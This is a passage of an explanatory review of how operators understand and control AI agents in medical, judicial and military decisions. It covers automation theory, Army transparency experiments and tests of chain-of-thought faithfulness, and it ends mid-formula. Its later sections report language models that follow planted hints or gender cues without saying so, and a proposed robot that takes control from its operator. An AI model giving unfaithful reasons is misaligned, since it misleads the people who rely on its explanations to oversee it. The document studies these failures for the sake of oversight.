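# AI agents that operators can understand and control in medical, judicial and military decisions

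## What it takes to understand an agent and keep control of it

Doctors, judges and military staff now make many of their decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these systems supply a single number, such as the estimated risk that a defendant will reoffend. Others draft a diagnosis, a ruling or a list of targets, and a few carry out part of the work themselves. A person usually remains formally in charge, but may not understand the system well enough to be in charge in practice. This is an old problem in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field first encountered it in power stations and cockpits, and most of the concepts in use today come from that research.

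An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and recommends or takes actions. The operator works with the agent, and the hospital, court or army expects them to accept, change or stop what it does. An override is an operator's decision against the agent's recommendation, and a sign-off is a responsible person's approval before a proposal takes effect. In decision support, the system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. In *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026) relay a distinction between these supportive systems, autonomous systems, which run without human intervention, and collaborative systems, in which person and machine interact more closely. A system that only recommends will still decide in effect if its operator approves everything.

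### Three senses of "intelligible"

An agent can be intelligible to its operator in three separate senses: the operator can foresee its behaviour, learn its reasons, or check its output.

People can often predict what an agent will do, explain how it reached an answer, or check whether the answer is right without being able to do the other two. A nurse who has worked for a year with an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may know which patients will set it off without knowing anything about its calculations. A doctor can check a proposed drug dose against a printed table without knowing how the software arrived at it. A doctor can also read a complete and accurate account of why the sepsis alarm went off and still not know whether the patient has sepsis, because the laboratory may have mixed up the blood samples.

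The difference between foreseeing what an agent will do and learning its reasons matters in practice. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report written with military operations in mind, divides transparency into two parts. Display transparency shows the operator what the system is doing as it happens, and explainability provides the logic behind an action or recommendation afterward. The US Army has run experiments on displays of an agent's reasoning. The committee judged that in fast-moving work, operators decide mainly from the live display, while explanations mostly help them understand the system better next time. Explanations can raise trust to the point of over-reliance, even when they contain nothing new. They are only worth having if they are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the output, because software that writes fluent text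 can supply a convincing reason that had no part in the result.

Giving operators a way to check an agent's decisions is harder. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and criteria, and at a speed, that the person can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". Meeting this requirement can mean giving up some performance, since much of the recent progress in AI, as the National Academies noted, came from techniques whose workings people cannot easily follow. Operators therefore often have to check the answer another way, such as by examining the patient.

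### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a standard way to describe how much an agent does alone. It splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

The scale has ten levels for decisions. At level 1 the person works unaided. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person afterwards only if asked, and at level 9 only if its own rules require it. At level 10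 the computer acts without involving anyone.

A sepsis agent might collect blood results entirely by itself, recommend one antibiotic (level 4) and be unable to give the drug. A single figure for its autonomy would therefore be no use to the doctor.

Lawyers and military planners tend to use broader categories. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until the operator approves it, which covers the scale up to level 5. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while the operator watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important because an operator who is too distracted or overwhelmed to respond blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. Being in the loop guarantees little by itself, since even someone who approves a proposal every twenty seconds meets this definition.

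### What automation leaves for people to do

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Bainbridge had described this change seventeen years earlier in a paper on process plants and flight decks. A designer who regards the operator as the unreliable part of the system automates every task that a machine can do and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. This arbitrary collection includes the two hardest tasks, watching for failure and taking over when it happens.

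Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring an automated plant may have become inexperienced at running it by hand. Operators are also asked to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills.

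A person taking over also needs a current picture of what is going on. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but a person just summoned by an alarm does not have that time. Human factors researchers call this picture situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. Mica Endsley formally defined it in 1995, according to *Situational Awareness*, an introductory page from the engineering association IEEE.

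Operators also find it hard to monitor an automated system. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to contain.

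Bainbridge thought the more serious irony was that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this checking an "impossible task". The operator can still judge at some higher level whether the computer's decisions look acceptable, but if the company installed it because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose view should prevail when the two disagree.

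Her remedies depended on how much time a failure leaves. If shutting down is cheap, the system should shut itself down. If there are several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If the failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Operators also need to maintain their skills, either by controlling the plant by hand for part of every shift or by practising on simulators. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to take control.

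Bainbridge argued from scattered studies and did not measure how fast skill is lost. Unlike a plant operator, a ward doctor still treats patients all day. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the particular judgement the agent has taken over, which the doctor may now rarely make unaided.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. For example, a doctor might prescribe the suggested antibiotic although the chart records an allergy, or overlook a fracture because the software marked the scan as normal. The opposite error, ignoring good advice, is also common. Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

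### Coactive design

If leaving people with the leftovers works badly, the alternative is to design the agent and the operator's job together. Engineers had long heard that machines should be good "teammates", but the word gave them nothing to build. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned it into three requirements:

- **Observability**: the operator can see the agent's state, its aims and the information it is using.
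- **Predictability**: the operator can foresee the agent's behaviour well enough to plan around it.
- **Directability**: the operator can change or stop what the agent does in time for it to matter.

All three apply in both directions between operator and agent. For example, an agent that warns a doctor about an allergy is directing the doctor. The aim is to have enough of each to support the particular ways the operator and agent depend on each other. More is not always better, because too much information can overwhelm an operator.

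The designer fills in an interdependence table to find out what is enough. The first columns list the job's subtasks and the knowledge, skills and resources each requires. The next columns name a performer for each subtask and the team members who could support that performer. The designer colours the performer's entry green if it can do the subtask, yellow if it is less than fully reliable, orange if it has some capacity but not enough, and red if it has none. A supporter's entry is green if help would save effort, yellow if help would improve reliability, orange if the performer cannot manage without help, and red if no help is possible. The designer then swaps the roles and repeats the exercise.

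Johnson and colleagues illustrate how the requirements follow from the colours with an earlier robot that could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable. A person could help with that judgement only if they could see the obstacle (observability), the robot reliably asked before proceeding (predictability), and the answer changed the robot's path (directability). In the original system, a picture and a yes-or-no question on a handheld screen were enough.

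The table below does the same for an invented agent that proposes treatment for sepsis, with a doctor in support.

| Subtask | Agent performs | Doctor supports | Doctor must see and foresee | Doctor must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate risk every minute from the monitors | Green | Red: nobody could keep up | That the calculation is running, and which patients it leaves out | Switch it off |
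| Recognise sepsis | Yellow: misses some cases | Yellow: can examine the patient | The readings behind the alert and how old they are | Dismiss an alert, raise one, correct a false reading |
| Find the source of infection | Orange: has only the record | Orange: examination is essential | The candidate sources; that the agent will stop and ask if none stands out | Enter the source, so that the agent revises the plan |
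| Choose antibiotic and dose | Yellow: the record may omit an allergy | Yellow: can ask the patient or family | The allergies and kidney function used; when the order will go out | Replace the drug or alter the dose before then |
| Set the volume of fluid | Yellow: may overlook a weak heart | Yellow: can watch for breathlessness | The next planned volume and what would raise it | Reduce or stop the fluid midway |

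For example, a screen that explained at length how the agent ranked the available drugs but didn't list the allergies it had used would fail the antibiotic row. The doctor is there only to catch a missing allergy, and needs that list to do so.

Johnson and colleagues tried the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot. The team first automated the grasp with a script that replayed a successful attempt. The script often failed because the robot could not verify its grip and the operator no longer had a chance to. The team then ran the script step by step and displayed each movement in advance, so that the operator could observe and predict it. But an operator who saw a mistake could only abort and start again, so the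 team finally let the operator modify, repeat or skip any step.

In the competition, the team used about 10 scripts in each of five hose runs. Half ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 failed, and the operator recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient virtual arm, but three of the five runs would have failed without the old joint-by-joint controls used for the other 1%.

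The team finished first of the 26 that qualified, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. That is weak evidence for the method, since the winners may also have had better walking software or better operators. The history of the script is more persuasive, because the same people, working on the same task, found that seeing and foreseeing a mistake helped them little until they could also correct it.

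### When an override helps

An operator who can change any of an agent's decisions may still make the results worse. Suppose an agent answers a yes/no question, such as whether to treat a patient for sepsis, and is right in 90 of 100 cases. The operator overrides 5 of its 10 errors, which corrects them, and 6 of its 90 correct answers, which turns them into errors. The result is 90 + 5 − 6 = 89 correct decisions, one fewer than the agent would have made alone.

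In general, let *a* be the share of cases in which the agent is right, *c* the share of its errors that the operator catches, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the operator wrongly overrides. The pair is then right in a share

*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

of cases, and the operator improves on the agent only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the operator must be more than nine times as likely to override an error as to override a correct answer. In the example the ratio is 0.5 to 0.067, or 7.5, which falls short. For an agent that is right 99% of the time the ratio has to exceed 99. Put more simply, more than half of all overrides must be right, and here only 5 of 11 were. With more than two options the test is stricter still, because an operator can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

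This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If the five errors caught were missed cases of sepsis and the six mistakes led only to short courses of unneeded antibiotics, most doctors would prefer the result of 89. An operator who would get only 80 cases right alone still does better with the agent.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

That last comparison was typical of the experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone, a small effect.

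The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In terms of the override calculation, people chose well when to override the AI on birds, but on hotel reviews their overrides lost four more correct answers per hundred than they gained.

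Tasks that required choosing among set options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks that required creating something showed a gain of 0.19 that was not statistically significant. Whether the AI gave an explanation or stated its confidence made no significant difference.

These results describe an earlier generation of systems, but the loss has persisted with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which gave some reason to expect the loss to fade. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the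 AI alone, the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Few experiments make that second comparison, and they vary a great deal, but the shortfall was still 0.20 after outlying experiments were removed.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors with the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. The review also describes radiologists who, on average, gained nothing from an AI's predictions because they gave the predictions too little weight.

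Unlike the older analysis, the newer one found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people spot the AI's errors. If the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will raise their scores. Confidence ratings may help more, but only to the extent that they show operators which cases to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which every AI was right 66% of the time, but some gave confidence ratings that better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely the person and the AI together were to outperform either alone.

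In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was also associated with better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. That favours the subtask-by-subtask approach of coactive design, but Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

On this evidence, a hospital whose agent is better than its doctors would get the highest average accuracy by letting the agent decide alone. But law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, and then the useful comparison is with people working alone. Researchers use the term complementarity for a person and an AI correcting each other's errors and so doing better together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) confines the term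 to arrangements in which people stay accountable for the final decision. The experiments also used tasks whose results researchers could score, whereas a judge setting a sentence or an officer weighing a target against the civilians near it has no correct answer to score against.

### Four questions

Anyone who wants to know whether an operator really controlled an agent in a clinic, court or military headquarters can ask the following questions.

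1. What could the operator see? This includes the data the agent used and their age, as well as its recommendation.
2. What could the operator predict, above all about the situations in which the agent goes wrong?
3. What could the operator change in the time available? A veto that takes ten minutes to exercise is no use against an action that takes one.
4. Who answered for the outcome? Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly take the blame, and some of them propose "meaningful human control" as the way to close it.

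## The US Army's experiments with agents that show their reasoning

In the 2010s the US military was planning for a single operator to supervise several unmanned vehicles. A software agent would propose which vehicle should go where, and the operator would approve or reject each plan. Bainbridge had called this checking job impossible. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory tried to make it manageable by showing more of the agent's workings on screen, then measured whether people caught more of its mistakes.

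### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model, known as SAT, of what the screen should show. Its three levels correspond to noticing, understanding and projecting, which together make up situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints the agent considered. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain those projections are.

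Suppose an operator has two drones and a ground robot, and the agent proposes sending a drone to look at a bridge. At level 1 the operator would see a map with each vehicle's position, speed and fuel. The proposed route would be a dashed line that turns solid once the operator approves it.

Level 2 would show why the agent did not choose the ground robot, which is closer. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which a vehicle's icon is larger if the vehicle can arrive sooner and fainter if it is poorly equipped for the task. The operator could see from a large, faint icon that the robot is nearby but lacks the right camera. A row of coloured blocks could show how much fuel each part of the plan would use, and turn red if the plan would take the drone's fuel below its refuelling limit.

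At level 3 the operator would see the expected arrival time and the chance of success. The margins around the drone's path would widen where the agent's confidence was lower, and a colour code would mark unreliable information, such as an old weather report.

Uncertainty is difficult to display because people read probabilities badly. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but the same change written as odds (19:1 to 99:1) looks like a fivefold increase. Chen and colleagues suggested using ranges and graphics instead of bare numbers, though they found the research on the best format "anything but clear".

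Chen and colleagues thought that when time is short, an operator might need only two of the three levels, the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3). They wanted operators to rely on agents appropriately and did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less.

### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people directing a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended two plans, a first choice and a second choice. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one with level 1 information, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as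 the commander's intent or an intelligence report, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports that participants performed better with each increase in transparency. With all three levels, they were best at both accepting the agent's favourite when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They took no longer to decide and their workload did not increase, although earlier research had found that transparency required more time and effort.

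Participants also trusted the agent more as the display showed more information, although the agent was wrong just as often. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that people trust an agent more when it shows them where it is unsure. A fuller display may instead just look more competent. The rise in trust fits either explanation, but participants also made better choices, so they were not simply following the agent more often.

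Mercado and colleagues had added projections and uncertainty together, so nobody could tell which had helped. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) added them one at a time in a similar base-defence task. The first display gave levels 1 and 2, the second added projections, and the third added uncertainty. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants again did best with the fullest display and that their workload again did not rise. This time they took significantly longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

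In a third project, participants watched a simulated street scene for threats while monitoring a robot "mule" that carried an infantry squad's supplies. Each participant used four displays, from level 1 alone up to all three levels with uncertainty. Adding projections helped people understand why the robot acted as it did and predict what it would do next. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in understanding and 10% of the variation in trust. Unlike in the earlier work, adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. Someone who is only monitoring a robot has less use for that information than an operator choosing between two plans, who can act on learning that one of them is uncertain.

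In all three experiments, each display included everything in the previous one. None tested a display with levels 1 and 3 but no reasoning, the combination Chen and colleagues had suggested for urgent decisions.

### The convoy experiments

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues measured complacency by how often people accepted a suggestion they should have rejected. Each participant supervised a convoy of three vehicles (their own, a drone and a ground robot) through a simulated city, on three missions of about half an hour each. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from headquarters.

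In each mission, an agent called RoboLeader made six suggestions to leave the planned route, each to avoid a hazard such as fog or a possible bomb. Four were right. Participants should have rejected the other two, because messages from headquarters showed that the original route was safe.

The 60 participants, whose average age was 21, were split into three groups of 20. The first group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw a reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. The third saw the reason and also how old the report behind it was, such as one hour or six hours. The percentages in the table were calculated from the averages that Wright and colleagues give for each group.

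| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and reason | Suggestion, reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions correctly rejected | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Right suggestions correctly accepted | 93% | 91% | 94% |
| All decisions correct | 78% | 87% | 82% |
| Average decision time | 7.6 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Trust in the agent (scale of 12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Participants caught many more of the agent's mistakes when it gave a short reason for its suggestions. On average, they accepted 3.25 of six wrong suggestions when the agent gave no reason and 1.14 when it gave one. Adding the age of the report raised the number to 2.65, undoing most of the gain. Both changes were statistically significant. For decisions overall, the improvement from adding a reason narrowly missed significance, and the decline after adding the report's age could easily be due to chance.

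Decision time and reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. But with 20 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only medium or large differences, so it could have missed a small increase in effort.

Giving the reason probably helped because people then knew what to check. Someone who reads "dense fog" can try to remember whether headquarters has mentioned fog. The age of the report raised the harder question of whether fog reported an hour ago is still there. Wright and colleagues had included the report's age to make people weigh the evidence more actively, but concluded that it was ambiguous and that people responded to this by deferring to the agent. People in this group also answered more questions about their surroundings correctly, so they may have been neglecting the route decisions in favour of their other tasks.

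Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) concluded in *Humans and Autonomy* that succinct explanations help and superfluous information hurts. But the age of a report is hardly superfluous, since a doctor deciding on a drug dose needs to know whether the blood result is from this morning or last week. Doctors also know roughly how quickly such results go out of date, whereas the convoy participants didn't know this about reports of fog. A display might work better if it showed that headquarters had sent a newer message about the same hazard, but the experiment did not test this.

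Trust was lowest in the group that performed best. This fits Chen and colleagues' prediction that a good display of an unreliable agent should lower trust, but Mercado and colleagues found the opposite. A designer who chose the convoy display by trust ratings would have picked the one that showed the age of the report, and operators would have missed more than twice as many of the agent's errors as with the display that gave only the reason.

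All three groups did better than RoboLeader, which was right only 67% of the time. It was easy to beat, since participants had all the information they needed to choose the right route without it. With a more accurate agent, the same behaviour would make operators less accurate than the agent alone. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time, and its operators catch 81% of its errors but reject 9% of its correct suggestions, as the group given reasons did. The operators would be right only 91% of the time. In practice, people would probably override a better agent less often, but then they might miss more of its errors.

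In a second experiment by Wright and colleagues, the map now showed hazards on the alternative route as well as the original one, and the agent's explanations listed each hazard and how much weight it had carried. Access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency this time. Ambiguous information again seemed to make people more complacent. Participants also differed more from one another. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that people who had scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation did better than those who had scored high, but only when the agent gave reasons. An explanation may add little when the map already shows what the operator needs to know, and some people may treat a longer explanation as a reason not to look at the map.

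*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, covered five studies of this kind, all by Chen and her collaborators. Showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, and transparency did not appear to affect workload or response time. But more information sometimes made performance worse, and the results for trust and ease of use were inconsistent. For example, uncertainty information raised usability ratings in the Mercado experiment and lowered them in an early report of the Stowers experiment. Bhaskara concluded that the findings did not establish how much information to show or what kind, and that researchers still had to work out why transparency has these effects.

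### Transparency in both directions

Participants in the convoy experiments could only accept or reject a suggestion. They could not tell RoboLeader that the fog had cleared and have it revise its suggestion. In coactive design terms, RoboLeader offered little directability. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues extended SAT so that information flows both ways. The agent shows its goals, reasoning and projections, and the operator can correct any of them.

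An agent might explain that it planned a route around three constraints. An operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters can then tell it to plan again with the other two. Without the explanation, the operator might never have realised that an irrelevant constraint was distorting the plan. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as the job becomes more urgent. The operator, who keeps authority over the agent, can tell it to give more weight to speed and let it revise the plan, or can suggest sending a drone and ask it to work out the consequences.

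For this to work, the agent also needs a model of the operator. The robot mule had a simple one, and its display showed what it took the squad to be doing, which would let a soldier notice a misunderstanding. Bhaskara describes a more ambitious proposal by the researcher Joseph Lyons, in which a robot would detect that its operator was tired or distressed, raise an alert, and then recommend that it be given more autonomy or take control itself if safety required it. Taking control would be a serious transfer of authority, since a robot that mistook concentration for distress could take over from an operator who was doing well.

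Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues proposed two-way transparency but had not yet tested whether it improves decisions. They noted that a chat box would require either extensive operator training or an agent very good at understanding ordinary language. Language models have largely removed that obstacle. But typing a correction still takes time and draws attention away from other work, such as watching for threats.

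### When there is no time to read

The convoy participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each suggestion. Once they did, the simulation paused until they made a decision. Everyone acknowledged in time, so nobody had to read a reason while the convoy was moving towards the hazard. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues conceded that the SAT experiments as a whole had tested static decisions, each "a frozen slice of time" that did not depend on the trials before it.

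Real operations do not pause, and Barnes, Chen and Hill wrote that when events move quickly it may not be practical for a human to approve each of an agent's decisions. In their example of missile defence, an operator can override the system until a critical moment, after which it responds to the incoming missile automatically. An operator with only a few seconds left before that moment may not have time to read even a one-line reason.

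Designers can respond by showing less. The robot mule's display used a few icons that a soldier could take in at a glance, whereas the displays for planning missions compared whole plans in detail. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues thought that rapid responses to emergencies were probably best automated, with people supervising the slower decisions. If a self-driving car's display tells the driver to act immediately, the driver may intervene wrongly or too late. The researchers recommended that the display warn of traffic and pedestrians further ahead, and that the car avoid collisions by itself.

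Operators can also review the agent's plans before the action starts. In the mission-planning system, they set priorities, such as speed or the choice of sensors, and then see how well each plan meets them. They can also settle beforehand which decisions the agent may make alone and in what circumstances. After the action, they can study the agent's explanations, which the National Academies committee thought were most useful at that stage.

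This is a reasonable answer to the problem of time, but the Army's experiments provide little evidence for it. Each trial stood alone, so they could not show whether studying the agent's reasoning on one mission helped anyone catch its errors on a later one. A direct test would give operators the reasons only in rehearsals and debriefings, then count the errors they caught at full speed. Preparation also works best for failures people have already seen. An operator who has learned that an agent overlooks cleared hazards will watch for that, but may still miss a new fault.

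The participants were also unlike the people who would use these systems. Those in the plan-choosing experiments were college students, and the convoy volunteers, recruited through a university, had about an hour and a half of training. Three of the 76 recruits fell asleep during their sessions and were excluded from the final 60. Volunteers received course credit or $15 an hour, and no one was held accountable for sending a convoy into danger. Experienced soldiers might be better at judging an hour-old report, but they might also have grown used to an agent that is nearly always right.

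RoboLeader was much simpler than current agents. The researchers decided in advance which of its suggestions would be wrong and what reason would appear beside each one, so participants only had to judge whether the reason was good. A language model writes its own explanation, which may not reflect how it reached its suggestion.

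## Tests of whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model usually gives its reasons as a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary prose leading to the answer. Working in steps often improves the answer and gives a doctor or judge something to read. An explanation that the reader can follow is legible, but it is not always faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over faithful ones.

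In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, character and age. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned gender. A manager who read any one of them would have had no reason to suspect bias, which only showed up when the researchers compared the two versions.

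In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that each step in a faithful chain of thought has to affect the answer. The chain also has to include every critical factor, but not every calculation inside the model. They want the steps to meet the relevant standards of reasoning, such as logic or law, but are less strict about this because a model can report bad reasoning accurately.

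Even that may be hard, because a language model does many calculations at once, while prose can only describe them one at a time. Barez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal calculations found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

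Developers still often assume that a model's chain of thought is a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought systems and found that 14 of the 35 medical papers relied on this assumption.

### The planted-hint test

Researchers can seldom trace an answer through a large model's internal calculations. The standard test instead gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the model reports it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it as follows:

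1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model changes its answer to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it for 50 of them, the score is 25%.

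Some models would have switched to the hinted answer, C, by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using questions that the model first answers correctly, and by keeping them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

The test goes back to work by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. In one version, they put the correct answer to every example question in the prompt in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on the next question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers that never mentioned the pattern.

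Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models more faithful at first, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the improvement soon levelled off.

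Young tested 12 models whose developers had released them for anyone to run. Their scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. The type of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
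| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The professor example is the closest of these to a hospital case, since an agent may read a senior doctor's opinion in the notes before it gives its own. The doctor using the agent might then mistake its agreement for a second opinion when it has only repeated the senior doctor's.

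These scores depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the figure Anthropic reported for it. Young suggests that the hints in the newer study were more explicit, that the judging was more generous and that the model may have changed. Even on the same transcripts, one method of judging gave an overall score of 69.7% and another 82.6%. The figures are more useful for comparing models within a study than for estimating how often a hospital's own agent will leave out something that influenced its decision.

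Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which may be all that a busy operator reads. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A hospital that showed doctors only the final answer would hide most mentions of what influenced the model's answer.

More recent models still follow simple hints without saying so. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on science questions that each could already answer. They measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were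 not the ones that hid this most often, so a hospital could not infer one rate from the other.

### Results on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models normally got about nine in ten right. When the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, they chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned this hint in 51% of cases and the other two models' almost never did, but Claude chose the wrong option about as often as they did. Turpin's trick of always putting the right answer at B had hardly any effect on these newer models.

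If a doctor plainly suggests an answer and the model adopts it without saying so, the model may just be doing as it was told, and the doctor already knows about the suggestion. The omission matters more if the suggestion comes from something the doctor has not read, such as a mistaken diagnosis in an old referral letter.

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five steps of reasoning, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one step's evidence at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The other steps could still have been real reasons, since several symptoms can point to the same diagnosis and a model that used all of them could reach it without any one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) treats this as the closest existing test of faithfulness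 in clinical reasoning, but notes that it was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

Matton and colleagues used no hints. They took 30 exam questions that each described a patient, removed one fact at a time, such as a test result, and collected 50 responses to each version. If *p*(*y*) is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to the full question and *q*(*y*) its probability once the fact is gone, the influence of the fact is

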